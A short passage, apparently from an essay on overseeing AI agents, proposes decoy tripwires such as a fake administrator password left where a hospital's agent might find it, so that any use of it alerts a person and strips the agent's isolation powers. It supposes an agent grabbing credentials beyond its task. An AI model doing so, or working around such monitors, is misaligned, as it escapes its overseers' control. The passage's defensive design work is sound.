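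Decoys avoid this weakness because they don't require the agent to cooperate. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. The hospital could do the same by leaving a fake administrator password where the agent might find it. No legitimate task requires that password, so false alarms should be rare. The first time anyone tries to use it, the harness should immediately call a person and remove the agent's power to isolate machines.
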